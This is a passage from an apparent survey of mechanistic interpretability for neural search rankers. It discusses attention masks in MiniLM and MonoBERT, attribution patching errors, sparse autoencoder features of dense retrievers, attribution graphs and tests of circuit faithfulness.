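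Vast and colleagues applied the bottleneck to attention. They divided the input into five parts (CLS, the query, the first SEP, the document and the second SEP), which gives 25 directions in which a head can move information, such as from document to query. Each direction in each head has a mask μ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the attention weights. The masks are trained to minimise

average of (z − z_μ)² + λ × (sum of all masks)

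where z is the original score and z_μ is the score with the masks in place. The first term penalises changes to the score, and the second penalises every direction that stays open. After training, Vast and colleagues kept the directions above a threshold and closed the others. The table shows nDCG@10 before and after, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Model | Directions kept | TREC, before and after | Other domains, before and after |
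|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 9% | 0.640, 0.615 | 0.453, 0.445 |
| MonoBERT-base | 15% | 0.635, 0.623 | 0.452, 0.442 |
| MonoBERT-large | 21% | 0.628, 0.610 | 0.440, 0.433 |

None of the differences on individual datasets was statistically significant, but all 12 TREC results fell, so the masks probably make ranking slightly worse. Even so, MiniLM can lose 91% of its attention directions and rank almost as well as before.

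These results also limit what we can conclude from the NIG lists. Vast and colleagues trained the masks only on web search data, yet the masked MonoBERT models lost no more than 0.02 on any dataset from another domain. If these models use special attention heads for finance or medicine, either the masks happened to keep the directions those heads need, or the models can do without them.

### Three stages

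The masks and the NIG scores for each direction suggest that information flows through all three models in similar stages:

1. **Early to middle layers:** query and document tokens exchange information with each other and among themselves.
2. **Later layers:** information moves mainly to the query tokens, in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base.
3. **Last few layers:** information moves to CLS, mostly from the query in MiniLM and from both query and document in the MonoBERT models.

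The second and third stages fit the circuit in MiniLM, where information about matches collects in the query tokens before four heads in layer 10 carry it to CLS.

The findings on the first stage contradict an earlier hypothesis by Zhan and colleagues that MonoBERT first processes the query and the document separately and compares them only afterwards. Vast and colleagues found the two kinds of transfer in the same layers, which suggests that the models can match words before computing their meaning in context. In support of this, they blocked attention between document tokens, starting at the first layer and extending the block upwards. Ranking quality began to fall only when the block reached about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and it stayed far better than random even with every layer blocked.

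The evidence against early independent processing of query and document is stronger for MiniLM than for MonoBERT-large, the model that Zhan and colleagues studied. Lu and colleagues independently found matching heads from layer 0 onwards in MiniLM. In MonoBERT-large, the heads that clearly respond to matches are mostly in layers 9 to 23, and the bottleneck was hardest to train. However, the masks kept a direction between query and document in head 1.9, the model's highest-scoring head, so some exchange probably happens early. Vast and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, since a summary near the end of their paper again describes the first step as independent processing.

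### Matching heads in all three models

To find out what the important heads do, Vast and colleagues compared attention for relevant and non-relevant passages. They took the largest attention weight each query token gives any document token, then averaged these maxima over the query tokens. If the average is 0.6 for a relevant passage and 0.2 for a random one, the head has a contrast of 0.4. They also measured entropy, which is low when attention concentrates on a few tokens. For example, entropy is 0.33 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for two weights of 0.5. A head that detects matches should have higher maximum attention and lower entropy for relevant passages.

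All three models have such heads. Some attend mainly to identical words, including 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM, 3.0 and 4.3 in MonoBERT-base, and 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large. Others, such as 9.2 in MiniLM and 17.9 in MonoBERT-large, attend to different words and may match them by meaning. These tend to be in later layers, presumably because computing a word's meaning requires context.

The contrast shrank when the non-relevant passages came from BM25, which selects passages that share words with the query. The strongest heads in the two smaller models still stood out, but heads 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large did not. These two heads seem to respond to shared words whether or not the passage is relevant. The comparison can't show how the heads behave when a model gets a passage wrong, because it included only passages where the model's prediction matched the human label.

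Vast and colleagues then looked for the cause of this behaviour in the heads' parameters. A head computes its attention from x to y as xᵀWy (before scaling and softmax), where W combines its query and key matrices. They decomposed W into singular values σₖ and pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, and calculated

Σ σₖ (uₖ · vₖ)

This sum equals the trace of W, the total of its diagonal entries. A large positive value means that tokens tend to attend to tokens with similar vectors. The study also checked whether W favours attention between query and document over attention within the document. Most, but not all, of the matching heads had both properties. This part of the study goes beyond scoring by proposing how a head finds a match.

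For MiniLM, eight of the ten heads with the highest NIG scores are among Lu and colleagues' 13 matching heads, whereas ten heads chosen at random from 144 would include about one. The agreement is strong, and Vast and colleagues take it as evidence that lighter methods can replace causal patching. But the NIG list alone would show where the circuit starts and not how it reaches the output. The top ten include neither the four heads that carry match information to CLS, which had the largest direct effects in path patching, nor the two that spread it through the query.

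Several of the same researchers have since built a tool for interpreting cross-encoders, presented in *IR Lens* (Branga-Peicu, Vast et al., 2026) at SIGIR in July 2026.

### When relevance appears in CLS

Vast and colleagues applied each model's final classifier to the CLS vector after every layer to see when relevance information reaches CLS. Predictions for relevant and non-relevant passages were nearly the same up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but separated around layer 3 in MonoBERT-base. The MonoBERT-large result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that, in their BERT-large reranker, evidence accumulated in CLS mainly after layer 16 and especially in the last layer.

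The classifier was not trained on earlier layers, so it could miss information that those layers encode differently. As a second test, Vast and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups of vectors. In MiniLM, relevant and non-relevant passages became easier to separate with each layer at the CLS, query and document positions. In MonoBERT-large, this happened mainly at CLS. They conclude that MiniLM computes much of the relevance signal in the query and document tokens before passing it to CLS, while MonoBERT-large collects less processed signals in CLS and refines them there. MonoBERT-base does some of both.

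This analysis is a kind of probe, so it shows where information is available but not where the model uses it. In MonoBERT-base, for example, CLS seems to contain relevance information from about layer 3, but blocking everything that flows into CLS did little harm until the block reached the last few layers. The model apparently doesn't need the early information, perhaps because the same information arrives again later.

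### Does MiniLM look for relevance or for its absence?

The study claims that MiniLM may base its predictions on signs that a passage is not relevant. Part of the evidence is that in attention heads 3.8 and 9.9, query and document tokens attend to each other more when the passage is not relevant, and they don't favour identical words. Two later heads, 9.10 and 10.11, also move more information from the document to the query for non-relevant passages.

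Vast and colleagues also intervened on the attention weights. For one query and an unrelated document, they set every weight to zero except the one from CLS to itself, which they raised from 0 to 1. In MiniLM, the predicted probability of relevance rose with this weight (a correlation of 0.92). The MonoBERT models showed no steady trend, and a version of MiniLM trained with harder non-relevant passages predicted "relevant" at every weight. So MiniLM leans towards "relevant" when CLS receives nothing from the query or the document, which may mean that it predicts "relevant" by default unless something in the text counts against the passage.

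One pair of texts in a heavily altered network is thin evidence. The claim also seems to conflict with the circuit of Lu and colleagues, in which matching words raise the score. But the two descriptions can produce the same scores. Let mᵢ be the strength of the match for query word i, from 0 to 1, and let wᵢ be the word's importance. A ranker that rewards matches computes

score = b + Σ wᵢmᵢ

and one that penalises missing matches computes

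score = c − Σ wᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

If b = c − Σ wᵢ, the two formulas give every document the same score. For example, the query "Where is Wellesley" might have a weight of 8 for "Wellesley", 1 for each other word, and c = 5. A document that matches every word then scores 5 under both formulas, and one that matches none scores −5. Lu and colleagues measured how the score changes when a document gains a matching word, and that change is also the same under both.

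The two accounts of MiniLM can both hold if "non-relevance" largely means the absence of expected matches. Suppose the heads in layer 10 lower the score for every important query word without a match. Cutting CLS off from the other tokens would then prevent that reduction and leave a high score, as Vast and colleagues observed. Disabling the matching heads would make every word look unmatched and lower the scores of all documents, as Lu and colleagues observed. This could be tested by setting the output of the four heads in layer 10 to zero for an unrelated document. If those heads lower the score for missing matches, the score should rise.

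The stronger claim, that MiniLM uses signals of non-relevance instead of relevance, is hard to accept because heads 4.9 and 7.9, which are among the model's most important, respond more to relevant passages. But heads 3.8 and 9.9 may well do something that the circuit leaves out, since path patching on pairs that differ by one matching word would miss a head that responds to unrelated content.

### High scores without relevance information

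In both MonoBERT models, NIG gave high scores to attention that moves information from the query to the first SEP token. Vast and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that SEP therefore collects evidence about relevance. First, if SEP held important information, the feed-forward neurons at that position should have high scores, but their scores were low. Second, blocking all attention within and between the query and the document reduced rankings on the TREC data to the level of chance, even though information could still pass through SEP.

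Vast and colleagues suggest that SEP acts as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move can put its weight on a token that carries little information. This would explain why other tokens attend to SEP, but it explains less well why attention from SEP to the query scored highly. They note that softmax makes NIG scores for attention hard to interpret on their own. They also have no explanation for negative scores, and they caution that a low score doesn't mean the model can do without a component.

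Softmax also caused a problem in Vast and colleagues' ablations. When they stopped CLS from receiving any vector except its own, MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking performance, while random orderings reach about a third of its average nDCG@10. The ablation should have removed all information about the passage from CLS, but they set the other weights to zero after softmax, so CLS's weight on itself still depended on the passage. Suppose that, before softmax divides by the total, CLS's value for itself is 1 and its values for all other tokens add up to 1 for a relevant passage and 3 for a non-relevant one. Its weight on itself is then 1/2 for the relevant passage and 1/4 for the non-relevant one, and setting the other weights to zero doesn't change this. Removing the other tokens before softmax would have prevented the leak, because CLS's weight on itself would then be 1 for every passage.

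If more attention from CLS to itself generally raises the score, as it did for the single pair, the leak implies that CLS usually attends to itself more when the passage is relevant. Evidence from all ten datasets would then support the idea that CLS attends to other tokens mainly to pick up signs that the passage is irrelevant.

### When attribution patching fails

Attribution patching has a different weakness, since it measures the slope at one point and assumes that it stays the same. Zhang and Wang write the error as

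true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. Suppose the output depends on an activation a through the BM25 factor 2.2a / (a + 1.2), and patching raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 1.375 − 1 = 0.375. The slope at 1 is 0.545, so attribution patching overestimates the effect by almost half. The second-order term is −0.248, which brings the estimate to 0.297. This is closer but now too low. Splitting the change into two steps and correcting each one gives 0.358.

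Zhang and Wang show that most of the error comes from later layers, so correcting it with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function fails. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang recommend a correction that accounts for the whole network and needs only one more backward pass per component.

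They tested it on language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using activation patching as the reference. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must work out who receives something, as in the example with Mary and John.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
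|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on factual recall. For Pythia, a single correction increased the error because the change in activation was too large for a second-order estimate.

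To save computation, Zhang and Wang correct only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In the BM25 example, the score is 0.248 / 0.545 = 0.45, above their threshold of 0.3 for flagging a component. On Pythia, this threshold flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. On the GPT-2 names task, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

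Uncorrected attribution patching can underrate an important component. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 ranks seventh by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang tested no rankers, so it isn't clear how often attribution patching makes such errors on rankers. When using it to screen a ranker, it is therefore safer to run activation patching on the flagged heads as well as the top-scoring ones.

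## Splitting activations into sparse features

A score for a head or neuron is hard to interpret if that component has several functions. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff inferred that late heads in bi-encoders may carry both gender and term-matching signals. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a high score for a neuron doesn't show which concept mattered. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this problem by representing an activation vector as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active for any one text.

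### Superposition

One proposed reason for mixed neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Suppose a network represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in two-dimensional vectors: "car" at (1, 0), "river" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "price" at (−0.5, −0.87). A text with "river" at strength 2 has the vector (−1, 1.73), and one with "price" at strength 2 has (−1, −1.73). Both vectors have −1 as their first entry, so that entry alone can't distinguish the two texts.

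Storing concepts this way works only if few of them are active at once. A text with all three at equal strength has the vector (0, 0), the same as a text with none.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, so such neurons don't prove that superposition is the cause.

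### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the original space. Training minimises

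‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active features.

In the three-concept example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions, with no constant terms. For a text about cars with strength 2, h is (2, 0). Its dot products with the directions are 2, −1 and −1, so ReLU leaves only "car" active, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. For a text about both cars and rivers, each with strength 2, h is (1, 1.73). The right two features activate, but at 1 instead of 2, so the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87) and the loss is 1.2. We chose these directions by hand, whereas a real autoencoder learns them from many activations.

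The penalty also shrinks the activations of the features the autoencoder finds. For the text about cars, an activation of z gives a loss of (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. Many newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations. A variant called BatchTopK keeps k per text on average, so complicated texts can have more.

### Naming the features of a dense retriever

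*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) applied this to search early on, using sparse autoencoders to interpret and steer dense retrievers. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) also tested whether the features preserve the ranking and whether people can use the features' names.

The study trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 24,576 features on SimLM embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries from MS MARCO. SimLM is a bi-encoder whose vectors have 768 entries. In the table, a reconstruction error of 1 would mean that the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average vector. The nDCG@10 column shows how well the rebuilt vectors rank passages for the 2019 TREC queries.

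| Active features per text | Reconstruction error | nDCG@10 | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.589 | 0.86 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.624 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.640 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.664 | 0.76 |
| Original vectors | 0 | 0.714 | 0.46 |

In the intruder test, a language model received the nine passages that activate a feature most strongly and one random passage that doesn't activate it, and had to pick out the random one. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 0.46 for the original vectors comes from treating each of the 768 entries as a feature. Park and colleagues give a reason to expect poor results from single entries. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every similarity score unchanged, so nothing in training pushes a concept to line up with any particular entry.

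The features that are easiest to interpret reconstruct the ranking least accurately. BM25 scores 0.506 on the same queries, so the rebuilt vectors lose about 60% of SimLM's lead over BM25 with 32 active features and about a quarter with 128. The order of the whole result list changes much less (the rank correlation with the original is at least 0.93), but people look at the top ten results. The features therefore describe a noticeably weaker ranker than SimLM.

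Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to name the features of the 32-feature version. The model read the 30 passages that most strongly activate a feature and summarised their common pattern in one to eight words. Some features are active in so many passages that they do little to distinguish one passage from another. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" activated far more strongly than any feature about money or history. Park and colleagues therefore weighted each feature by its IDF, as BM25 does with words, and "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" then ranked first.

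Six graduate students then tested the names. Given the names of a passage's active features, they picked the right passage out of ten in 94% of 600 cases. Given the names for a query and two passages, they predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of pair. These are good results, but the first task was fairly easy because the other nine passages were random. In the second, students could pick the passage whose list overlapped more with the query's, even if the names were wrong. Repeating the tests with arbitrary labels would have shown how much the names helped.

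A feature's name may also fit only its strongest activations. The language model wrote each name from the feature's top 30 passages, and the intruder test used the top nine. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that weak activations of language-model features often mix several concepts. A feature that fits its name in those 30 passages could therefore mean something else in a passage that activates it weakly.

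### Shared features and the similarity score

It is tempting to explain a match by listing the features that the query and document share. If qᵢ and dⱼ are their feature activations and wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the dot product of the rebuilt vectors is

q̂ · d̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ dⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

leaving out the decoder's constant term. Only shared features would count if all the directions were at right angles, but 24,576 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. In the three-concept example, a query about cars and a document about rivers, each with strength 2, have a dot product of −2 although they share no feature.

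Park and colleagues use shared features to explain a failed search for "which pathogen depends on living cells". SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top, while the correct passage, about viruses, didn't make the top 1,000. They attribute this to the query sharing an immune-system feature with the wrong passage and lacking the correct passage's feature for viruses that need host cells. This is a useful starting point, but the query also shares a feature for "living" with the correct passage. Multiplying the published activations gives 15.5 for that match and 9.8 for the immune-system match, so the immune-system feature can't be the whole explanation.

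A missing feature is also weak evidence that the concept is missing. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word.

Even so, the features contain relevance information. Park and colleagues put them into a BM25-style formula, using feature activations in place of word counts. The 128-feature version reached an nDCG@10 of 0.686 on the 2019 queries, compared with 0.664 for the vectors rebuilt from its features. *Latent Terms* (2026) also extracts sparse features from dense retrievers and reports that they can serve directly as a vocabulary for BM25. However, scoring the features with BM25 creates a new ranker, and its success doesn't show that the original ranker combines them in the same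 way.

### Features that change between training runs

Training a second autoencoder on the same activations may produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting values between runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across runs. Autoencoders that keep the k largest activations were less stable across runs than those with a sparsity penalty.

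In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that this matters less than one might expect from the percentage. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and each unstable feature had little effect by itself. The unstable features also reflected structure that reappeared in every run. For example, features might span the same plane each time but lie along different axes within it. An explanation that depends on one rare feature is therefore risky, and retraining the autoencoder to check whether the feature reappears would be sensible. Park and colleagues don't report such a check for SimLM.

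### Xetrieval

The features that a query and document share can be disappointingly vague. For a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage about surplus value, an ordinary sparse autoencoder found only "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, try to get more specific explanations of a bi-encoder's similarity score, mainly using the retriever e5-large. Their method has five steps:

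1. A language model writes three texts about each training document: a summary, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers.
2. The retriever embeds these texts. For each type, a small network learns to predict the text's vector from the document's own vector, so new documents don't need a language model.
3. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the vectors of queries, documents and generated texts.
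4. A language model names the features from texts that strongly activate them.
5. The explanation lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of four document vectors, the original and the three predicted ones.

For the Marx example, this gives "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". These names are much more informative, but the last two features are inactive in the document's original vector, which is the only document vector the retriever uses to compute its score. The explanation might therefore describe a good reason for the match that isn't what produced the score.

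To test this, Cai and colleagues changed the original document vector by either erasing the part along the selected features' directions or keeping only that part. Suppose the query vector is (1, 0) and the document vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Erasing the first direction lowers the similarity to 0, and keeping only that direction raises it to 1. On all seven datasets, erasing the selected features lowered the similarity and keeping only them raised it. On average, both effects were larger than with the same number of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Document features outside the overlap had the opposite effect.

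So the selected directions affect the score, even when a feature is inactive in the autoencoder. But features that are active in the query tend to point towards the query, so removing those directions from the document will usually lower the similarity. The comparison also favours Xetrieval, because Cai and colleagues used every shared feature of the ordinary autoencoder, but for Xetrieval they took the same number of the strongest features from a pool enlarged by the three extra vectors. Comparing the strongest few features from each method would be fairer.

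Another experiment used 30% of the queries to choose features that were active together more often in relevant pairs than in irrelevant ones, then tested them on the remaining queries. Weakening these features made rankings worse on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved rankings. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, perhaps because its topics vary so much. Testing on separate queries makes this stronger evidence that the features matter for relevance, although the rankings came from rebuilt vectors rather than from the original retriever.

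Cai and colleagues also tested the names by giving a language model each name with a balanced set of texts and asking it to identify the texts that activate the feature. The model did better with Xetrieval's names than with those from an ordinary autoencoder or an untrained one. Qwen3-32B both wrote and tested the names, so a person might find them less clear.

An earlier version, listed on Hugging Face, was titled *Xetrieval: Mechanistically Explaining Dense Retrieval*. The revised title drops "mechanistically", which seems right because the method intervenes on the retriever's final vectors but doesn't trace how the network computes them.

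### Attribution graphs

To trace a computation, we need features that explain how a layer's input becomes its output. A transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

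Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers creates a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

A 50% match is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output. The local model then necessarily gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

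Fixing the attention weights makes the connections between features linear. In an attribution graph, the nodes are mainly active features, along with input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input. The incoming edges add up to that feature's total input, much as integrated gradients add up to the change in a score. The graph thus combines attribution with a proposed mechanism, because its scores run from one internal step to the next instead of straight from input to output.

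A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%.

One traced example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the graph shows several paths working in parallel. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports sums ending in 5. On another, features for the approximate size of the two numbers support a sum of about 92, and together the paths lead to 95.

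Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. When they reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to 8, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change, but not always which digit would replace it.

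### How much the graphs explain

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later studies mostly measure how well the replacement model fits the original. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This score is the share of the influence from input to output that passes through features. The remaining fifth or so passes through error terms, which are unexplained. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The gap between 98.7% and 50% suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and the prompts.

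A replacement model can match the original's outputs and still compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known computation. Suppose the original network uses A to compute B in layer 2, and uses B to compute C in layer 5. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write the outputs for both B and C. The sparsity penalty favours this because it needs one active feature instead of two, but the graph shows A leading straight to C. Removing B from the original network would eliminate C, while the graph predicts no effect. The paper also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where transcoders limited to one layer sometimes implied a very different circuit from cross-layer ones.

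According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other organisations had replicated and extended the method by late 2026. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. But Barez and colleagues found few uses of cross-layer transcoders, and none of those they list concerns ranking. They think uses are rare partly because these transcoders are hard to train, with one for Gemma 2 9B taking about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip.

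Cost should be less of an obstacle for the small cross-encoders in ranking research. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters, ignoring constant terms, as

N = (e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. MiniLM has 12 layers and a residual stream of length 384. If e is 32, its transcoder would have about 425 million parameters. That is 13 times as many as MiniLM itself, but still far fewer than in most current language models.

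The fixed attention weights are a bigger problem. In the circuit that Lu and colleagues found in MiniLM, attention heads perform most of the known computation, and their attention weights measure how well the query matches the document. For the query "Where is Wellesley", an attribution graph could show that information moved from "Wellesley" in the document to "Wellesley" in the query, but not why an attention head connected the two words. Explaining that step would still require path patching and direct study of the heads.

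## Testing whether a circuit explanation is right

A circuit explanation is a claim that certain components carry out a computation and that each has a particular role. If it is right, the circuit should reproduce the behaviour even after researchers switch off everything else. The circuit should include all the components that matter and only those. The explanation should also predict the results of new experiments.

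In 2022, Wang and colleagues turned these requirements into measurements for their circuit in GPT-2 small, which predicts "Mary" as the person John gave a drink to. GPT-2 was already old then and is tiny by current standards, but this is the most studied circuit in any language model, so we know unusually well how its explanation performs when tested.

### The indirect-object circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 finds the names in the prompt, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads detect that the prompt mentions "John" twice. Subject-inhibition heads use this to turn attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The rest of the 26 heads play smaller parts.

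The first measure is faithfulness, or how well the circuit works alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences containing three different names. They left the feed-forward layers running. They then measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 for the whole model, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The circuit alone reached 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's logit difference.

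A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a ranker has two identical sets of matching heads, and either set is enough for the full score. A circuit that contains only one set is perfectly faithful. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads K from both the circuit C and the whole model M and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

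Here F is the average logit difference. If K is the set of matching heads in the circuit, removing K makes the circuit fail, but the full ranker still works using the other set, so incompleteness is large. For a complete circuit, incompleteness is small for every choice of K.

GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. After they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, incompleteness was small for random choices of K and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the most damaging choices found values of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

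The minimality test checks for idle heads by measuring whether removing each one changes the result after some other set of heads has been removed. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and some heads contribute very little.

Testing only faithfulness would have favoured a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

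For the prediction test, Wang and colleagues wrote new sentences. If GPT-2 discards repeated names, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The results matched the prediction, although Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

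### Different ways to measure the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit and changed only the details of the measurement. They listed seven earlier studies of model components and circuits, and no two had used the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead replaced only what passed along the connections outside the circuit, which fits that description better, and got a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% is also an error, because it means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the model does. Replacing activations at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, lowered the scores.

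A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. The real circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. Its scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

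Some of these choices change what the test measures. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must also compute that. Replacing the output with its average over other sentences about people keeps this information. Whether the early feed-forward layers in Reusch and Belinkov's models looked essential depended on the same choice. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know what replaced the rest of the network.

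### Causal abstraction

Faithfulness tests show whether a set of components is enough to reproduce the network's behavior, but not what those components compute. To test that, researchers write a simple algorithm and match its intermediate steps to activations in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching activations always give the same output.

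Take a toy ranker for one-word queries. Our hypothesis is that it counts the matches and then multiplies the count by the word's rarity.

| Run | Count | Rarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quebec", one match | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| "tool", three matches | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "Quebec", with the count copied from "tool" | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| "Quebec", with the rarity copied from "tool" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose we think certain activations in layer 3 hold the count. We save them from the run on "tool" and copy them into the run on "Quebec". If we are right, the score should rise from 6 to exactly 18. This is activation patching with a stricter standard, because the score has to change to the value we predicted.

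Another ranker might add the word's rarity once for each match, which for "tool" gives 2 + 2 + 2. It gives every document the same score as the first ranker does, but its intermediate value is a total weighted by rarity. This total is 6 in both runs, so copying it leaves the score at 6 instead of raising it to 18.

Researchers call these swaps interchange interventions, and they report the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. For a real ranker, they would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal, or check only which of two documents ranks higher.

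A network might spread the count over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, a few of which should hold the count. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network under five assumptions, so passing the test shows almost nothing. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. A flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the count itself, and pick new activations that make the network output 18, even if the network never counted anything.

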